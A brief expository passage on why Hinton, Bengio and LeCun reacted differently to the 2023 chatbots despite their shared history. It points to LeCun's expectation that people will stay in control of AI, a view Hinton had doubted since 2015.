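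Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all worked through the field's lean years, shared the Turing Award and seen the field suddenly become wealthy. They reacted differently to the same chatbots in 2023, so their shared history cannot explain the difference. LeCun's stated reason for his reaction is that he expects people to stay in control of what they build, which Hinton had doubted since at least 2015.
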